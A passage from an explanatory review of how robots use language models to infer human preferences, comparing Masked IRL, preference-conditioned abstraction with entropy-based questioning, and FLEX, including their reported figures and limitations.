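All these figures come from cases in which ordinary knowledge gives the right answer. Hot appliances are dangerous, coffee damages electronics, and T is a consonant. The figures don't measure how often a language model would be wrong about someone with unusual preferences.

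### When the instruction is ambiguous

If the person says only "stay away", the robot can't tell whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person. *Masked IRL* uses another language model, GPT-5, to compare the demonstration with the shortest path between its start and end points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, GPT-5 should rewrite the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". When several readings fit, it should return all of them.

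The rewritten instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of selected inputs that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the model selected.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Rewritten | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

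Recall falls slightly with rewriting, although the researchers state that rewriting improves every measure. The drop is small relative to the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that rewriting removes irrelevant inputs without recovering missing ones. Unlike deletion, the masking loss can tolerate some missing inputs.

Rewriting improved reward predictions on new preferences for all the methods tested. However, the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting, so a robot that rewrote each instruction once would probably do somewhat worse.

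When the laptop is right in front of the person, comparing the demonstration with the shortest path can't show which of the two the demonstration is meant to avoid, because a path around one also goes around the other. The language model must then rely on its prior. It returned an average of only 1.12 readings per instruction, so it rarely gave more than one.

### Asking the person

A robot could ask the person when the language model is unsure. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for pairs of scenes in which a person behaves differently and the instruction doesn't explain why. For example, someone might carry coffee straight across a desk when a cushion is there but go around when a laptop is there. GPT-4 receives descriptions of both scenes, proposes explanations and gives each a probability. If the entropy of these probabilities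 is above 1.0, the robot asks the person.

Suppose GPT-4 generates three explanations. If their probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39 nats, and the robot accepts the most probable explanation. If each has a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.10 nats, and the robot asks the person.

In nine simulated tasks with widely shared preferences, such as avoiding a hot stove, the robot used GPT-4's best guess. It succeeded significantly more often than the baselines in four of them. Each task used 20 simulated demonstrations and only five test scenes.

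Twelve people then described personal preferences, including a favourite food and a type of object to avoid. Robots that used these descriptions did significantly better than robots that selected features from the task instruction alone (p < .05). The instruction-only robots did best among those that didn't ask about preferences, which suggests that guessing a personal preference was no better than leaving it out. Participants found describing a preference in a sentence much less effortful and less frustrating than editing a feature list (p < .001 for each).

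The test of the robot's decision to ask was weaker. GPT-4's entropy was higher on the three personal tasks than on the nine ordinary ones (p = .005), but Peng and colleagues chose the threshold for asking after seeing these results. A more basic problem is that entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with whether it is right. If GPT-4 is 90% sure that the laptop explains a detour, the robot won't ask, even if the person was protecting a glass apple.

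Letting people check the list avoids this problem but doesn't always improve the result. When the 18 people in the earlier imitation study could edit GPT-4's lists, the robots performed about as well as with the unedited ones, because those were already mostly right. Checking should help more with personal preferences, and Peng and colleagues recommend it for those and for high-stakes tasks.

### Features the robot can't measure, and lists it can't escape

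Naming a feature in words, like tracing it by hand, helps only if the robot's data contain what the feature depends on. For example, a language model can't write working code for how full a cup is if the robot has no data about the cup's contents. FLEX's code receives whole trajectories, so unlike a feature learned from individual states, it could in principle estimate speed from successive positions. However, the researchers tested only slow handling of rigid objects.

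When Peng and colleagues tried their two imitation methods on Spot, most failures occurred because the vision system detected an object in the camera images but described it badly. The language model then judged the object's relevance from the wrong name.

FLEX also relies on choices that a designer made in advance. To widen "laptop" to "electronic devices", it uses properties that the researchers listed for each object. The laptop's are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". If a person wants to protect expensive objects but nobody has listed "expensive" as a property, FLEX can't form the right category.

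The prompt includes sample code for a distance penalty that stops at a fixed radius, and the language model is likely to copy that shape into its own formulas whether or not it suits the person. The sample also averages the penalty over all matching objects. Suppose carrying a cup over a laptop gives a total penalty of 3. If the feature also covers a phone and a calculator, and the cup still passes only over the laptop, the total falls to 1. The robot can raise the feature's weight to compensate, but the penalty for the laptop will shrink again whenever someone puts another device on the table.

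The language model's assumptions also limit the feature list. The FLEX researchers acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also uses corrections only to choose features, so a request to stay even further from the laptop does not directly change the weight on distance from it.

A mistake in choosing features can prevent later safeguards from working. Merker and colleagues use a language model to screen out irrelevant features. If it discards distance to the glass apple, their robot will never ask about the apple, even if the demonstrations pass it at widely varying distances. If the robot instead kept the discarded features with a small prior probability, it would ask some extra questions but could still find the mistake.
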